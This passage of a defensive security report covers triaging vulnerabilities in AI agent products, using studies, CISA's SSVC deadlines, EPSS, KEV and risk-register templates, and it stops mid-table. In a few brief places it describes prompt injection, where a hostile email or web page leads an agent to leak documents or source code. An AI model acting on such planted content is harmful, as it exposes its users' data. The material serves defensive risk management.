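Known flaws are common in the packages that open-source language models depend on. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the code repositories of 52 models in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*. They found 482 Python packages in the code and collected records of 890 vulnerabilities in those packages from the security company Snyk. They then checked the repositories that had files listing required packages and versions.

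Of 33 repositories with such files, 25 (76%) allowed at least one version with a known vulnerability. One of the study's tables lists 30 repositories, but the share would be high either way. About 20% of the requirements that named an exact version were affected, compared with 28.5% of those that gave a range.

The second figure probably overstates the danger. Liu and colleagues counted a version range as affected if it included any vulnerable version, even though a new installation would often use a later, fixed one. A lock file would show which version a project uses. The researchers also didn't test whether the projects run the vulnerable code, so the 76% measures possible exposure in the repositories, not successful attacks on the models.

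The median vulnerability became public 56.2 months, or almost five years, after the first affected version was released. An earlier study of Python packages in general found a median of 39 months. Liu and colleagues suggest that packages used by language models get less scrutiny.

The comparison is weak evidence for that explanation. TensorFlow, Django and Ansible account for 71% of the vulnerabilities, and the last two are general-purpose software. The median therefore depends heavily on a few projects. The starting date may also be too early for some flaws, because an advisory can list all earlier versions as affected even if nobody tested the oldest ones.

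The vulnerabilities were not yet publicly known during the 56 months, and about 69% had a fix before they became public. But because of the long delay, a clean scan can become out of date even if the software hasn't changed. A team has to compare its inventory with new records every day, even for systems that nobody has touched in years. It should also keep old inventories so that it can work out how long it ran a vulnerable version and which logs to check.

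### How many matches lead to harm

Most matches that scanners report may be false alarms. Zhou and colleagues checked 113 alerts by hand in 16 projects and confirmed only nine. The other 92% were false, mainly because the projects never used the vulnerable part of a package. Checking which functions the projects call removed 62% of the false alarms. The sample is small and includes few AI projects, but the result was similar in the four Python projects, where they confirmed four of 28 alerts.

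In October 2026, Ji, Wei and colleagues tested the same question on AI agents in *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*. Their tool, OSCAR, gives an agent the same task twice, once with a vulnerable version of a package and once with the fixed version. It checks whether the difference between the two runs is consistent with the flaw, then traces how far the effect travelled, for example into a file or the text the model reads.

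The first test of OSCAR used 50 cases, 28 in which the flaw had a real effect and 22 in which it didn't. A reachability check flagged all 28 real cases but also 16 of the harmless ones. In nine of those 16, the agent ran the vulnerable code without the conditions that trigger the flaw. OSCAR found 27 of the 28 real cases and raised one false alarm.

The researchers then scanned five agents, including Goose and OpenCode, inside an open-source system for automated research:

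| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Package entries scanned | 5,941 |
| Package versions with known vulnerabilities | 117 |
| Different CVE identifiers for those versions | 303 |
| Reachable cases, counted separately for each agent | 25 |
| Cases with a confirmed effect | 9 |

The nine cases involve five different CVE identifiers, because one flaw in Requests and one in an MCP server called mobile-mcp each affected three agents. Those five are less than 2% of the 303 identifiers. A team that entered every match in its risk register as a confirmed risk would have around 300 entries, nearly all without evidence of harm.

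However, nine is a minimum. Ji and colleagues wrote tasks to trigger each flaw, and a negative result applies only to the task and input they used. They may also have lacked the evidence to confirm an effect in some of the other 16 cases. The figures don't show how often these flaws cause harm in everyday use, because ordinary users might never create the conditions that trigger them.

Some of the confirmed cases would be hard to notice. In five, the effect reached the text that the model reads. In one of these, a stored credential went to the wrong server and then appeared in the model's input. In the other four, the agent created or changed files outside the intended folder, and the tool's reply didn't show it, so a team that reviewed only the agent's conversation would have missed these changes.

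### When "not reachable" is wrong

Reachability checks can reduce the number of alerts but can also hide real problems. In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) tested two Python command-line programs. They used Joern, a code-analysis tool, to find functions the programs supposedly couldn't reach, then ran the programs to see which functions were used.

In the first program, 113 of the 123 functions classed as unreachable ran. In the second, 19 of 24 did. All five security warnings in the first program's supposedly unreachable code were in functions that ran.

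These mistakes are likely in Python because programs often pass functions around as values and decide which one to call while running. One missing link can cut off everything beyond it. In the first program, restoring four links made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. The researchers also tried a rule that changed doubtful results to "unknown". It caught 62 of the 113 errors, but none of the five security warnings.

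These error rates aren't typical of all Python software, because the researchers chose programs on which Joern disagreed with a call map made by hand. Neither program is an AI product, but an agent's model also chooses tools while running, so a check that reads only the code could easily miss a path.

A team should therefore record a match as "possible", "reachable" or "effect confirmed" instead of yes or no. It can give less attention to a flaw that seems unreachable, but should keep the match on file and install the fix when it next updates the product.

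### Tools that staff install themselves

No matching method can help with software that isn't in the inventory. An employee can install a coding agent or connect an MCP server in a few minutes, often without the IT department's help.

MCP servers are hard to find automatically because applications store server settings in different places. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications that use these servers. About 85% keep the list of servers in a file, but only 31% of those call it `mcp.json`. Almost a quarter use a database or browser storage, some in addition to a file.

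A search of company laptops for `mcp.json` would therefore work for only about 26% of these applications. It might find a larger share of the servers in use, since the study counts little-known and popular applications equally. Majeed and colleagues studied code rather than workplaces, so their results show why unapproved servers are hard to find, but not how many employees install them.

They also found that 63% of the applications let the model use an enabled tool without asking the user first. An unlisted MCP server can therefore cause harm without anyone approving the particular action.

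An MCP server with no matching CVE record may still have flaws. In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) ran code-analysis tools on 222 open-source MCP servers and found at least one possible weakness in 191 of them (86%). These findings are not confirmed vulnerabilities, so the true share could be lower. But the result is a good reason to review an unfamiliar server's code and permissions instead of relying on a clean CVE scan.

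To find unapproved tools, a team can list the programs and browser extensions on managed laptops, look in the known configuration folders of popular AI applications, and check network logs for connections to AI providers. It can also review which outside applications staff have allowed to read company email or files. These searches won't fully cover personal devices.

### Products that update themselves

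Automatic updates usually make a product safer, but they can make its inventory entry out of date within days. New versions of OpenClaw come out so often that a monthly inventory may list a version that no laptop still runs. The scanner then raises alerts for flaws that an update has already fixed.

An update can also introduce a flaw. For example, the error in OpenClaw's script for contributors first appeared in version 2026.1.8, so a developer with an older copy of the source code wasn't affected until they updated it. A scanner using last month's inventory would miss the change.

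MCP servers can change with even less notice. Some configuration files start a server with a command that downloads the package when needed, without specifying a version. Two laptops with identical files can then run different versions, so the inventory has to record the running version as well as the file's contents.

The available measurements cover manual updates. Liu and colleagues studied 52 language-model repositories and found that only nine had merged code changes that dealt with vulnerabilities. When those projects updated a vulnerable package, half of the updates came within 11 days of the fixed version's release, but the slowest took 502 days. Automatic updates would probably be faster, although these figures don't show by how much.

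For products that update themselves, the safest method is to read the version from each device when a new CVE record arrives. The team should also record whether automatic updates are on and when one last succeeded, because a laptop that has been switched off for a month may still have an old version.

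## Deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first

Matching can turn up hundreds of flaws in a team's AI software, more than the team can fix at once. Four methods can help it choose an order: CVSS, EPSS, the KEV catalogue and SSVC, a decision tree that sets a deadline based on a few answers about a flaw. They measure different things, so they often disagree, and each has gaps that matter for AI products.

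### What each method takes in and puts out

| Method | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How an attacker reaches the flaw, what access or help they need, and how much harm they can do | A score from 0 to 10 |
| EPSS | Details of the CVE record, public exploit code and attacks that sensors have detected | A daily probability of exploitation in the next 30 days |
| KEV catalogue | Reliable evidence that attackers have used the flaw | Listed or not listed, with a date |
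| SSVC | Answers to short questions about the flaw and the system that contains it | An action or a deadline |

An organisation can build its own SSVC tree, but the most influential one belongs to CISA. On 10 June 2026 the agency issued a directive that bases US civilian agencies' patching deadlines on risk instead of severity scores. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) asks four questions:

- Is the affected system publicly exposed, meaning that strangers can reach it over a network such as the internet?
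- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Does the attacker gain partial or total control?

The answers produce these deadlines, according to CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*, a guide from the coordination centre that maintains SSVC:

| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
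|---|---|---|---|---|
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days + check | 3 days | 3 days + check |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + check |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |

"Check" means the agency must also look for signs that an attacker has already broken in. "Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which could be months away. A flaw that meets any three of the four conditions has a three-day deadline.

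The check has to begin before the patch is applied. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA's guidance tells agencies to collect evidence in memory first, because switching a computer off destroys it. Agencies should decide within two hours of a KEV listing whether the flaw needs this check, and finish a report within 72 hours.

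Agencies must meet the deadlines starting 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026) is making matching rules mandatory for its cloud providers by the same date. The directive doesn't bind private companies, but CISA encourages them to follow it.

The new deadlines are much shorter than the two to three weeks agencies used to get on average, but they apply to few flaws. CISA tried the tree on one agency's vulnerabilities and found that 1% needed a fix within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet the three-day deadline.

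Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median fix took 43 days. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* gives these figures, which CISA took from a Verizon report. They cover organisations in general, so federal agencies may do better.

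### Where the methods fail on AI products

Nearly half the AI records in Trend Micro's series had no CVSS score, so a team could not use CVSS to prioritize them. Most new records have a score, but often only the CNA's.

CVSS scores also take little account of an agent's permissions. Suppose one employee runs OpenClaw on a spare laptop with no accounts connected, and another has given it access to company email and the source code. The same flaw has the same published score on both machines, but an attacker gains far more from the second. A team can adjust the score to its organisation's setup by filling in CVSS's optional inputs, but only if its inventory lists what each agent can reach.

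EPSS only scores flaws that have a CVE identifier, so it can't rate the OpenClaw flaws that have only a GHSA identifier. It is also trained on past attacks, and most AI products have little attack history. The security company Expel published EPSS scores for Langflow, the tool for assembling AI workflows, after CISA had listed six Langflow flaws as exploited. Two of the six, CVE-2026-55255 and CVE-2026-9198, had scores of 29% and 17%.

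Both figures could be right, because the attacks CISA confirmed may have stopped. But a team that fixed only vulnerabilities with an EPSS score above 50% would have left both flaws open.

The KEV catalogue has the opposite weakness. Although a listing is strong evidence that attackers have exploited a flaw, a flaw's absence is only weak evidence that they haven't. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) describes attacks on the company's "canaries", real servers it leaves vulnerable to watch intruders. Attackers used 61 newly exploited flaws against them in six months, and only 12 were in CISA's catalogue. VulnCheck has an interest in this result because it runs a competing list, but it observed the attacks directly on its own servers.

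NIST has proposed another metric, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities, which estimates the probability that attackers have already used a flaw (Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026)). It could point to flaws missing from the KEV catalogue. But NIST calculates it from past EPSS scores, so it would probably underestimate the same AI flaws.

According to the directive, CISA publishes the answers to three of the questions in its tree for every CVE, so agencies only have to work out whether a system is exposed. But VulnCheck found answers for only 45.8% of CVEs. For the rest, someone has to judge whether an attack can be automated and how much control it would give the attacker.

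A bigger problem for agents is the definition of "exposed". An email assistant on a company's internal network counts as not exposed because strangers can't connect to it, even though it reads email they send. A prompt injection flaw that let such an email extract a few documents would probably count as partial control in the tree. The deadline would then be 60 days if the attack were automatable, or the next upgrade otherwise.

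CISA acknowledges that the directive focuses on the edge of the network. It argues that attackers already inside mostly use valid passwords and badly configured systems instead of product flaws, so other defences work better there. That reasoning is weaker for AI agents, which often hold valid credentials for email, files and code. An attacker who hijacks an agent through a product flaw gets those credentials too. A sensible local rule is to treat an agent as exposed if it reads anything strangers can write.

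### OWASP's proposed score for agents

OWASP has proposed an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) that takes an agent's abilities into account. Version 0.5, a draft from 2025, averages the CVSS score with a second score for the agent:

AIVSS = (CVSS + A) / 2 × T

A runs from 0 to 10. The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 point for each of ten traits, including how independently it acts, which tools it can use and whether it remembers earlier sessions. T is a multiplier that depends on how far exploitation has progressed.

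The second score adds information that CVSS lacks, but averaging is a poor way to combine the two. Suppose a flaw has a CVSS score of 10 and is in a product with few agent-like traits, so that A is 4. With T at 1, the combined score is (10 + 4) / 2, or 7, even though having few agent-like traits doesn't make the flaw less dangerous.

The result also depends heavily on the assessor. If two people differ by half a point on every trait, their final scores can differ by 2.5. The draft is more useful as a checklist of questions about an agent than as a way to rank agents against other software.

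### Ranking three AI vulnerabilities

The three flaws below are in Flowise (which is similar to Langflow), Langflow, and OpenClaw. The first section covers the OpenClaw flaw's record.

| | Flowise, CVE-2025-59528 | Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | OpenClaw, CVE-2026-53806 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record published | 22 September 2025 | 7 April 2025 | 11 June 2026 |
| CVSS 3.1 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| EPSS | 90.18% | 100%, rounded | About 0.4% |
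| KEV catalogue | Not on Expel's list of August 2026 | Listed 5 May 2025 | Not listed |
| CISA deadline if exposed | 3 days | 3 days + check | 14 days |
| CISA deadline if not exposed | 60 days | 3 days + check | Next upgrade |

The first two EPSS figures are from Expel's post, published after mid-August 2026, and the third is from 11 November. The OpenClaw deadlines are based on CISA's own assessment that an attack can't be automated but gives total control. The deadlines for the other two are based on the assumption that an attack can be automated and gives total control, which is likely because both flaws let a stranger run code on a server with default settings.

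CVSS ranks Flowise first, but by a margin too small to mean much. EPSS and the KEV catalogue both rank Langflow first. The catalogue doesn't distinguish between the other two, although their EPSS figures are 90 points apart.

CISA's tree also puts Langflow first, but the order of Flowise and OpenClaw depends on where they run. If both are reachable from the internet, Flowise has the shorter deadline. If OpenClaw is reachable but Flowise runs on an internal server, OpenClaw has to be fixed in 14 days and Flowise in 60.

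OWASP's draft could reverse the order. If an assessor gave OpenClaw 8 for its agent-like traits and the other two products 4 each, the scores with T set to 1 would be 8.4 for OpenClaw, 7.0 for Flowise and 6.9 for Langflow. The flaw with an EPSS of 0.4% would rank above one that attackers have used for more than a year, which is hard to defend.

For most teams, CISA's decision tree is the best starting point because it is based on both attackers' behaviour and the organisation's own setup. EPSS can then rank flaws with the same deadline. Flaws in an agent with wide permissions should have a shorter deadline than the tree gives them, but flaws with confirmed exploitation should still be fixed first.

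Scanners can miss even highly ranked flaws. Expel checked whether three major scanning companies, Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7, had published identifiers for the AI flaws it considered most worrying. Coverage was 100% for Langflow but only 33% for Flowise, even though all three Flowise flaws had an EPSS of about 60% or more.

### How often attackers exploit AI products

Expel monitors more than 1,250 CVEs in AI products from 50 vendors and puts the "actual AI exploitation risk" at 4.2%. That figure comes from 33 flaws in ten products, which together had 770 CVEs in Expel's table, not from the full set of 1,250. Dividing 33 by 770 gives 4.3%, close to the published figure, while dividing by 1,250 gives 2.6%.

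Expel chose three flaws for each of nine products and six for Langflow, so the total of 33 isn't a count of exploited flaws either. A product with ten exploited flaws would have contributed only three. Expel also accepted demonstration code and EPSS scores as "exploit evidence", so some of the 33 may never have been used in an attack.

The total is uncertain too. Expel's table lists 102 CVEs for OpenClaw, but Kroah-Hartman had counted 495 by the end of June. Using his number would lower the share to about 2.8%. So the 4.2% is best read as the share of flaws that Expel picked out as worrying in ten popular products.

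The KEV catalogue gives a firmer minimum. Expel lists 11 "AI" entries up to 19 August 2026, but one is a flaw in Trivy, which is a security scanner, not an AI product. The other ten are six flaws in Langflow, two in LiteLLM (a gateway that connects applications to many models), one in Ray and one in MLflow, which manages machine-learning projects. Ten is 0.8% of 1,250. With the MONAI Label flaw that CISA added in November, the catalogue has at least 11 AI entries.

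VulnCheck, which keeps a broader list, recorded first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. Of these, 28 (5.7%) were in AI products, including Flowise, OpenClaw, n8n and Ollama, which runs models on a user's own computer. VulnCheck saw attacks on its canaries using 10 of the 28.

AI products made up 4.4% of all CVE records in 2025 by Trend Micro's broad count, and at least 2.2% in 2026 by Google's narrower one. Attackers may therefore use flaws in AI products somewhat more often than average, but VulnCheck defines the category differently, and 28 flaws are too few to confirm this. Website content systems accounted for a third of the 495.

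VulnCheck also gathered 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI and confirmed exploitation of 14, or 1.3%. This result is easy to confuse with the ones above, but it mostly covers flaws in ordinary software. VulnCheck names 11 affected products, including Windows, the Linux kernel and the publishing tool Ghost. OpenClaw is the only AI product among them.

Attackers don't appear to favour flaws found by AI, since the 1.3% is close to VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVE records for the same six months, which was 1.4%. However, many of the 1,061 flaws had been public only briefly, so the share could still rise.

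### Langflow from disclosure to listed exploitation

No other AI product has as many KEV entries on Expel's list as Langflow. For four of its six flaws, the time from disclosure to listing varied from about a week to half a year:

| Flaw | Made public | Added to KEV | Time between | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 7 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 | 28 days | 1.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 17 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 8 days | 1.9.0 |
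| CVE-2025-34291 | December 2025 | 21 May 2026 | Over 5 months | 1.7.0 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | January 2026 | 21 July 2026 | About 6 months | 1.9.0 |

CISA added the other two, CVE-2026-55255 (fixed in version 1.9.2) and CVE-2026-9198 (fixed in version 1.10.1), on 7 July and 5 August 2026. A team that responded to each listing would have upgraded six times in 15 months, or fewer if it always moved to the newest release. Version 1.10.1 should fix all six vulnerabilities. Expel's table gives 1.3.0 as the fix for CVE-2026-0770 but links to release 1.9.0, so 1.9.0 is the safer choice.

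Had CISA's decision tree existed in April 2025, it would have set a three-day deadline for fixing the first flaw on exposed Langflow servers, because an attack could be automated and gave total control. A team following the tree would have finished by 10 April, 25 days before a team waiting for the KEV listing would have started.

The six entries also understate the attacks on Langflow. VulnCheck saw intruders use two more flaws, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027, that were not in CISA's catalogue when it wrote its report. A workflow tool is a good target because it holds the keys to the services it connects. The intruders collected stored credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, installed cryptocurrency miners, and tried to move on to other systems.

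Expel traces all six listed flaws to Langflow running code or workflows without properly checking who had made the request. Turning off automatic login and keeping the server off the public internet would have reduced the risk from several of them before any patch was available.

### How quickly attacks follow disclosure

The published measurements seem to conflict, mainly because they count different flaws. In the table below, Google's figures come from Greig (2026), in *Google*, and the figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, come from Lbath and colleagues.

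| Measured by | Flaws counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues | Flaws added to KEV within 90 days of their CVE record | Median of 2 to 5 days from record to listing, every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| VulnCheck | 495 flaws of any age with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026 | Median of 80 days from record to evidence, down from 120 in 2025 |
| Google | Flaws both disclosed and exploited in the period | 141 from January to August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025 |
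| Mandiant | Flaws that attackers exploited, before or after a patch | Mean of 63 days from patch to attack in 2018–2019, 5 in 2023 and about −7 in 2025 |

The median time to listing can change a lot depending on which flaws are counted. For the four Langflow flaws in the previous table, it is a little over three months. With a 90-day limit, only the first two count, and the median is 18 days.

The limit makes sense for the comparison Lbath and colleagues wanted to make. Flaws from 2026 haven't had time to show up as late cases, so including late cases from earlier years would make 2026 look faster. Their result is good evidence that CISA lists the quickly exploited flaws no sooner than before, but it can't show whether more flaws are being exploited or how long the slower ones take.

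The fall in VulnCheck's median from 120 to 80 days may reflect fewer old flaws in its data rather than faster attacks on new ones. The share of flaws that had been public for over a year fell from 36% in 2025 to 30% in the first half of 2026, which lowers the median even if attackers exploit new flaws as quickly as before. The share with evidence of exploitation within 31 days of publication was about 38% in both periods.

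VulnCheck also found that the share exploited by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. The categories exploited fastest included security tools and device management software, but not AI products.

News reports can leave out which flaws a statistic covers. VulnCheck found that half of the flaws that attackers exploited were exploited within 80 days, and those flaws are a tiny minority of the total. The Decoder's *AI finds plenty of security flaws* reported this as "half of all flaws." A manager who believed that would try to patch everything within weeks.

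Google's figures, which measure how many flaws are exploited rather than how quickly, average 17.6 a month in 2026, up two thirds from 10.6 in 2025. That gives defenders more urgent work, but CVE records more than doubled, so the chance that any one new flaw would be exploited probably fell. VulnCheck, by contrast, found that the number exploited within a month of publication held steady at about 200 per half-year. Its list is larger and includes many website plug-ins, which may hide a rise among the products Google follows.

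Mandiant's negative figure means that, on average, the first attack came a week before the patch. A few flaws that attackers used in secret for months can pull that average below zero. Most of the figure's fall happened before 2024, when AI systems weren't yet finding flaws in real software.

Attackers can still exploit individual vulnerabilities very quickly. After the disclosure of CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that an AI agent had found, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days and five more within seven. An organisation that took the typical 43 days to fix it would have done so weeks after these attacks began.

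The evidence supports a short deadline for fixing a small number of flaws and doesn't support rushing the rest. If attackers have already used roughly a quarter of exploited flaws by the day the CVE record appears, a patching deadline that starts that day can't prevent those attacks. Network restrictions and narrow permissions for agents have to prevent them.

### What hasty patching can cost

A run of outages in November 2026 raised the question of whether organisations are now patching too fast. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed on 11 November, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States on 13 November. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had problems over the next few days, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press story on KSL. Senator Mark Warner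 saw good reason to think that efforts to make systems safer had caused the disruptions.

The strongest evidence for that concerns the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed patches to PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. AI had helped find serious flaws in it. Some systems did "not come back up" after the patches, and a network for classified messages went down on 17 November.

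But the case is better evidence about patching in general than about rushed patching. DiMolfetta reports in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (2026) that on 27 October CISA ordered civilian agencies to deal with the flaws by that Thursday. The NSA's outage came 19 days after that deadline, during what the agency called scheduled maintenance. CISA's directives don't apply to national security systems in any case.

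The other outages are even weaker evidence. Microsoft traced part of its failure to a hidden defect in a network fix, but it had been rolling out that fix since the summer, so the work was not rushed. Apple blamed an internal update and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and neither mentioned a security patch. None of the outages is known to involve a fix for an AI product.

Older measurements give a better idea of the ordinary risk. Lbath and colleagues cite two studies. In one, 3% of automated security updates to software dependencies stopped the project from building. In the other, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. A team that installs hundreds of updates should expect a few to break something and a few to need repeating, even if it doesn't rush.

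If an exposed Langflow server has a known exploited flaw, a small chance that the update breaks some workflows is better than leaving the server open to intruders who steal credentials. A failed update may be the larger danger for an internal tool with a flaw that nobody has exploited. Sorting flaws by risk therefore also reduces outages, because fewer updates have to skip normal testing.

Taking a system off the internet can allow more time for those tests, because the directive lets the deadline change when that happens. The deadline for the Flowise flaw would go from three days to 60. The deadline for the Langflow flaw would stay at three days, because the flaw is in the KEV catalogue and an attacker may already be inside. In that case, the team can disconnect the server, preserve the evidence, and test the new version on a copy for a few hours before installing it, with the old version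 ready in case the update fails.

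## Keeping the risk register current

A team that has matched and ranked its flaws needs a vulnerability queue and a separate risk register. The queue holds every match that someone still has to check or fix. It can run to thousands of items a year, and most should leave within weeks. The register holds the few risks that need a decision from someone with authority over money or operations, and each stays there until that person has dealt with it. Without a register, nobody owns the risks that no patch removes, such as prompt injection. But if the team copies its whole queue into the register, managers can't find the decisions they have to make.

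### From the queue to the register

NIST's IR 8286 series explains how to connect cybersecurity to the other risks an organisation manages. Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, describe registers at three levels. Each important system has one, its entries feed a register for the department or subsidiary, and the most serious risks reach the top of the enterprise, where they compete for money with legal and financial risks. The vulnerability queue sits below all of these, so a team also needs rules for moving an item up. It should create or update a register entry when:

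- it can't fix a flaw by the deadline
- no fix exists, or only the provider can apply one
- someone wants to accept the risk instead of fixing the flaw
- the same product or kind of mistake keeps coming back
- one flaw affects several systems.

Everything else can stay in the queue until someone closes it. Most CVEs should be handled this way, since Ji and colleagues confirmed an effect for only five of the 303 CVE identifiers they matched to agents.

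Repeated and shared flaws are easy to underrate when each is assessed separately. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) warns that minor audit findings can spread through several systems and add up to a larger risk. Suppose ten departments each run an agent, and each puts the yearly chance of a break-in at 5%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If all ten run the same release, a single flaw could expose them all at once, so the chance might stay closer to 5%, but the damage could be ten times as great. Whoever combines the registers can't tell these cases apart unless each entry names the product.

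In December 2025, NIST also published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The draft has separate headings for securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. These headings also work as register categories, because a flaw in a company's agent and a phishing campaign written by AI usually need different owners.

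### What an entry should contain

The template by Quinn and colleagues has 12 fields, including likelihood, impact, response, cost and owner. It has no field for the review date, which they suggest keeping in a separate "risk detail record". For AI products that change every few days, the date belongs in the register itself. NIST says each risk description should combine the asset, the threat, the weakness and the consequence. A description such as "OpenClaw vulnerability" is incomplete because it includes only one of these.

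Here is a completed entry for an imaginary company whose 40 developers use OpenClaw:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID and priority | AI-007, high |
| Risk description | An outsider could use a flaw in OpenClaw, or a hostile web page that it reads, to steal source code and access keys from a developer's laptop and then alter the company's product |
| Category | Securing AI systems |
| Product and systems | OpenClaw on 40 laptops; versions in the inventory |
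| Linked queue items | CVE-2026-53806; CVE-2026-41391; GHSA-3cw3-5vxw-g2h3 (no CVE identifier) |
| ATLAS label | AML.T0051.001, release 2026.07, for the hostile web page |
| Likelihood | Moderate: no linked flaw in the KEV catalogue, but frequent new advisories |
| Impact | High: some laptops hold keys to the build server |
| Exposure (likelihood and impact combined) | High |
| Response | Mitigate: turn on automatic updates, remove the keys, require approval for commands |
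| Cost | 60 staff hours, then 4 a month |
| Owner | Head of engineering |
| Decision | Accept the remaining risk until 28 February 2027 |
| Status | 37 laptops done, 3 outstanding |
| Source records last checked | 4 December 2026 |
| Last full review | 1 December 2026 |

The team can close the two CVE items in the queue once every laptop has version 2026.5.12 or later. The third item stays open until someone confirms which release contains the fix. The register entry stays open after all three items are closed, because the next OpenClaw flaw would threaten the same source code.

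Each risk acceptance needs an end date and a named person. When a deadline passes and nobody acts, the organisation has accepted the risk without deciding to, and NIST wants these implicit acceptances reported to managers too. NIST advises organisations new to this work to start with a few top risks, and to fix urgent problems without waiting for a complete register. NIST's template is available as JSON and CSV files, so a program can fill in the linked records and dates while people write the rest.

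### How many hours the queue takes

The monthly workload in hours is

H = N × s × f × m / 60

where N is the number of new CVE records, s is the share that concern AI products, f is the share that the inventory filter keeps, and m is the number of minutes a person spends on each.

In October 2026, N was 16,949. Applying the 4.42% AI share that Girnus and colleagues found for 2025 gives about 750 AI records. Reading all of them at an assumed 20 minutes each would take 250 hours, more than one full-time job. If an inventory filter keeps 5% of them, the remaining 37 or so would take about 12 hours.

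The filter affects the result far more than the uncertainty about AI's share does. Using the 2.2% minimum from Google's narrower count would halve the hours, while the filter cuts them by a factor of 20. But the 5% is also an assumption, and one popular agent can make it too low. OpenClaw alone was getting 4.4 advisories a day in the spring, or about 130 a month, which would take 44 hours to review at 20 minutes each. A team can avoid most of that work by reviewing releases instead of individual flaws, since one upgrade often fixes many.

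The formula also leaves out records that the filter can't match. NIST had supplied no product name for about half of the records published from mid-April to mid-June. If half of the 750 AI records also lack one from NIST, and someone spends two minutes on each checking whether the company has the product, that adds 12 hours and doubles the total. The real figure should be lower, because some CNAs supply product names themselves.

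Whether the team keeps up depends on the number of items that arrive each month (a) and the number it can finish (c). Starting from a backlog of B₀, the backlog after t months is

B = B₀ + (a − c) × t

as long as some items are waiting. If a stays above c, the backlog grows without limit. With 37 arrivals a month and ten hours to spend on them, a team finishes 30 and falls behind by seven or eight. After a year, it has about 90 unread items, however carefully it ranks them.

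The team also needs more time than the average workload requires, because records arrive unevenly and it can't save the spare hours of a quiet week. In the simplest model of a queue with random arrivals, the average number of items waiting or being worked on is u / (1 − u), where u is the share of the team's capacity in use. That gives nine items at 90% and 19 at 95%. Vendors that publish in large batches make the waits longer.

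Arrivals are also growing. A team with 20 hours a month can finish 60 items, and 37 now arrive each month. The number of CVE records published from January to October was 2.26 times as high in 2026 as in 2025, a rate that doubles it about every ten months. If the team's arrivals grow at that rate, it will fall behind in about seven months. To keep up, it can add staff, remove AI products that nobody needs, turn on automatic updates, or let low-risk flaws wait for the next upgrade without individual review. Closing old items without reading them would reduce the reported backlog but leave the flaws unfixed.

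### How entries go out of date

An entry can become wrong within a month even if nobody at the organisation changes anything, often because the list of affected versions has changed. NIST used to re-analyse every enriched record that was later modified. Since April, it has done so only when it knows of a change that materially affects its own data, although users can request a new analysis. Suppose a vendor reports that a flaw affects versions before 2.0, then corrects this to versions before 2.1. Until NIST notices the correction, the NVD's product data may still list 2.0 as unaffected, and a scanner that relies on that data would miss the flaw.

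A CNA can also withdraw a CVE identifier. VulnCheck's second CVE record for Ray lasted less than a week, but the servers it described still had authentication switched off. When a CNA rejects an identifier, a team should record the rejection and decide separately whether its own system is exposed. If two records turn out to describe the same flaw, the team should keep both identifiers in one entry, because an old scan report may use either.

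Fixes are sometimes incomplete. In the older study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% were. Vendors usually announce the second fix under a new identifier, so nothing prompts the team to reopen the item it closed. The simplest remedy is to search closed items for the same product and component whenever a new record arrives.

Some changes that affect risk never appear in a public vulnerability database. A provider can replace the model behind a hosted assistant, or an employee can connect the assistant to another mailbox. These changes can increase the damage a known flaw could do without changing its severity score. The owner can learn of them only from the inventory and the provider's release notes.

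### What the MCP dataset study found

Even a carefully built list of AI vulnerabilities needs checking against its sources. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, searched the CVE list for "MCP" and "Model Context Protocol" and retrieved 119 records disclosed from January 2025 to February 2026. They removed records in four steps:

| Reason for removal | Records removed | Records left |
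|---|---|---|
| Duplicate, reserved or rejected | 11 | 108 |
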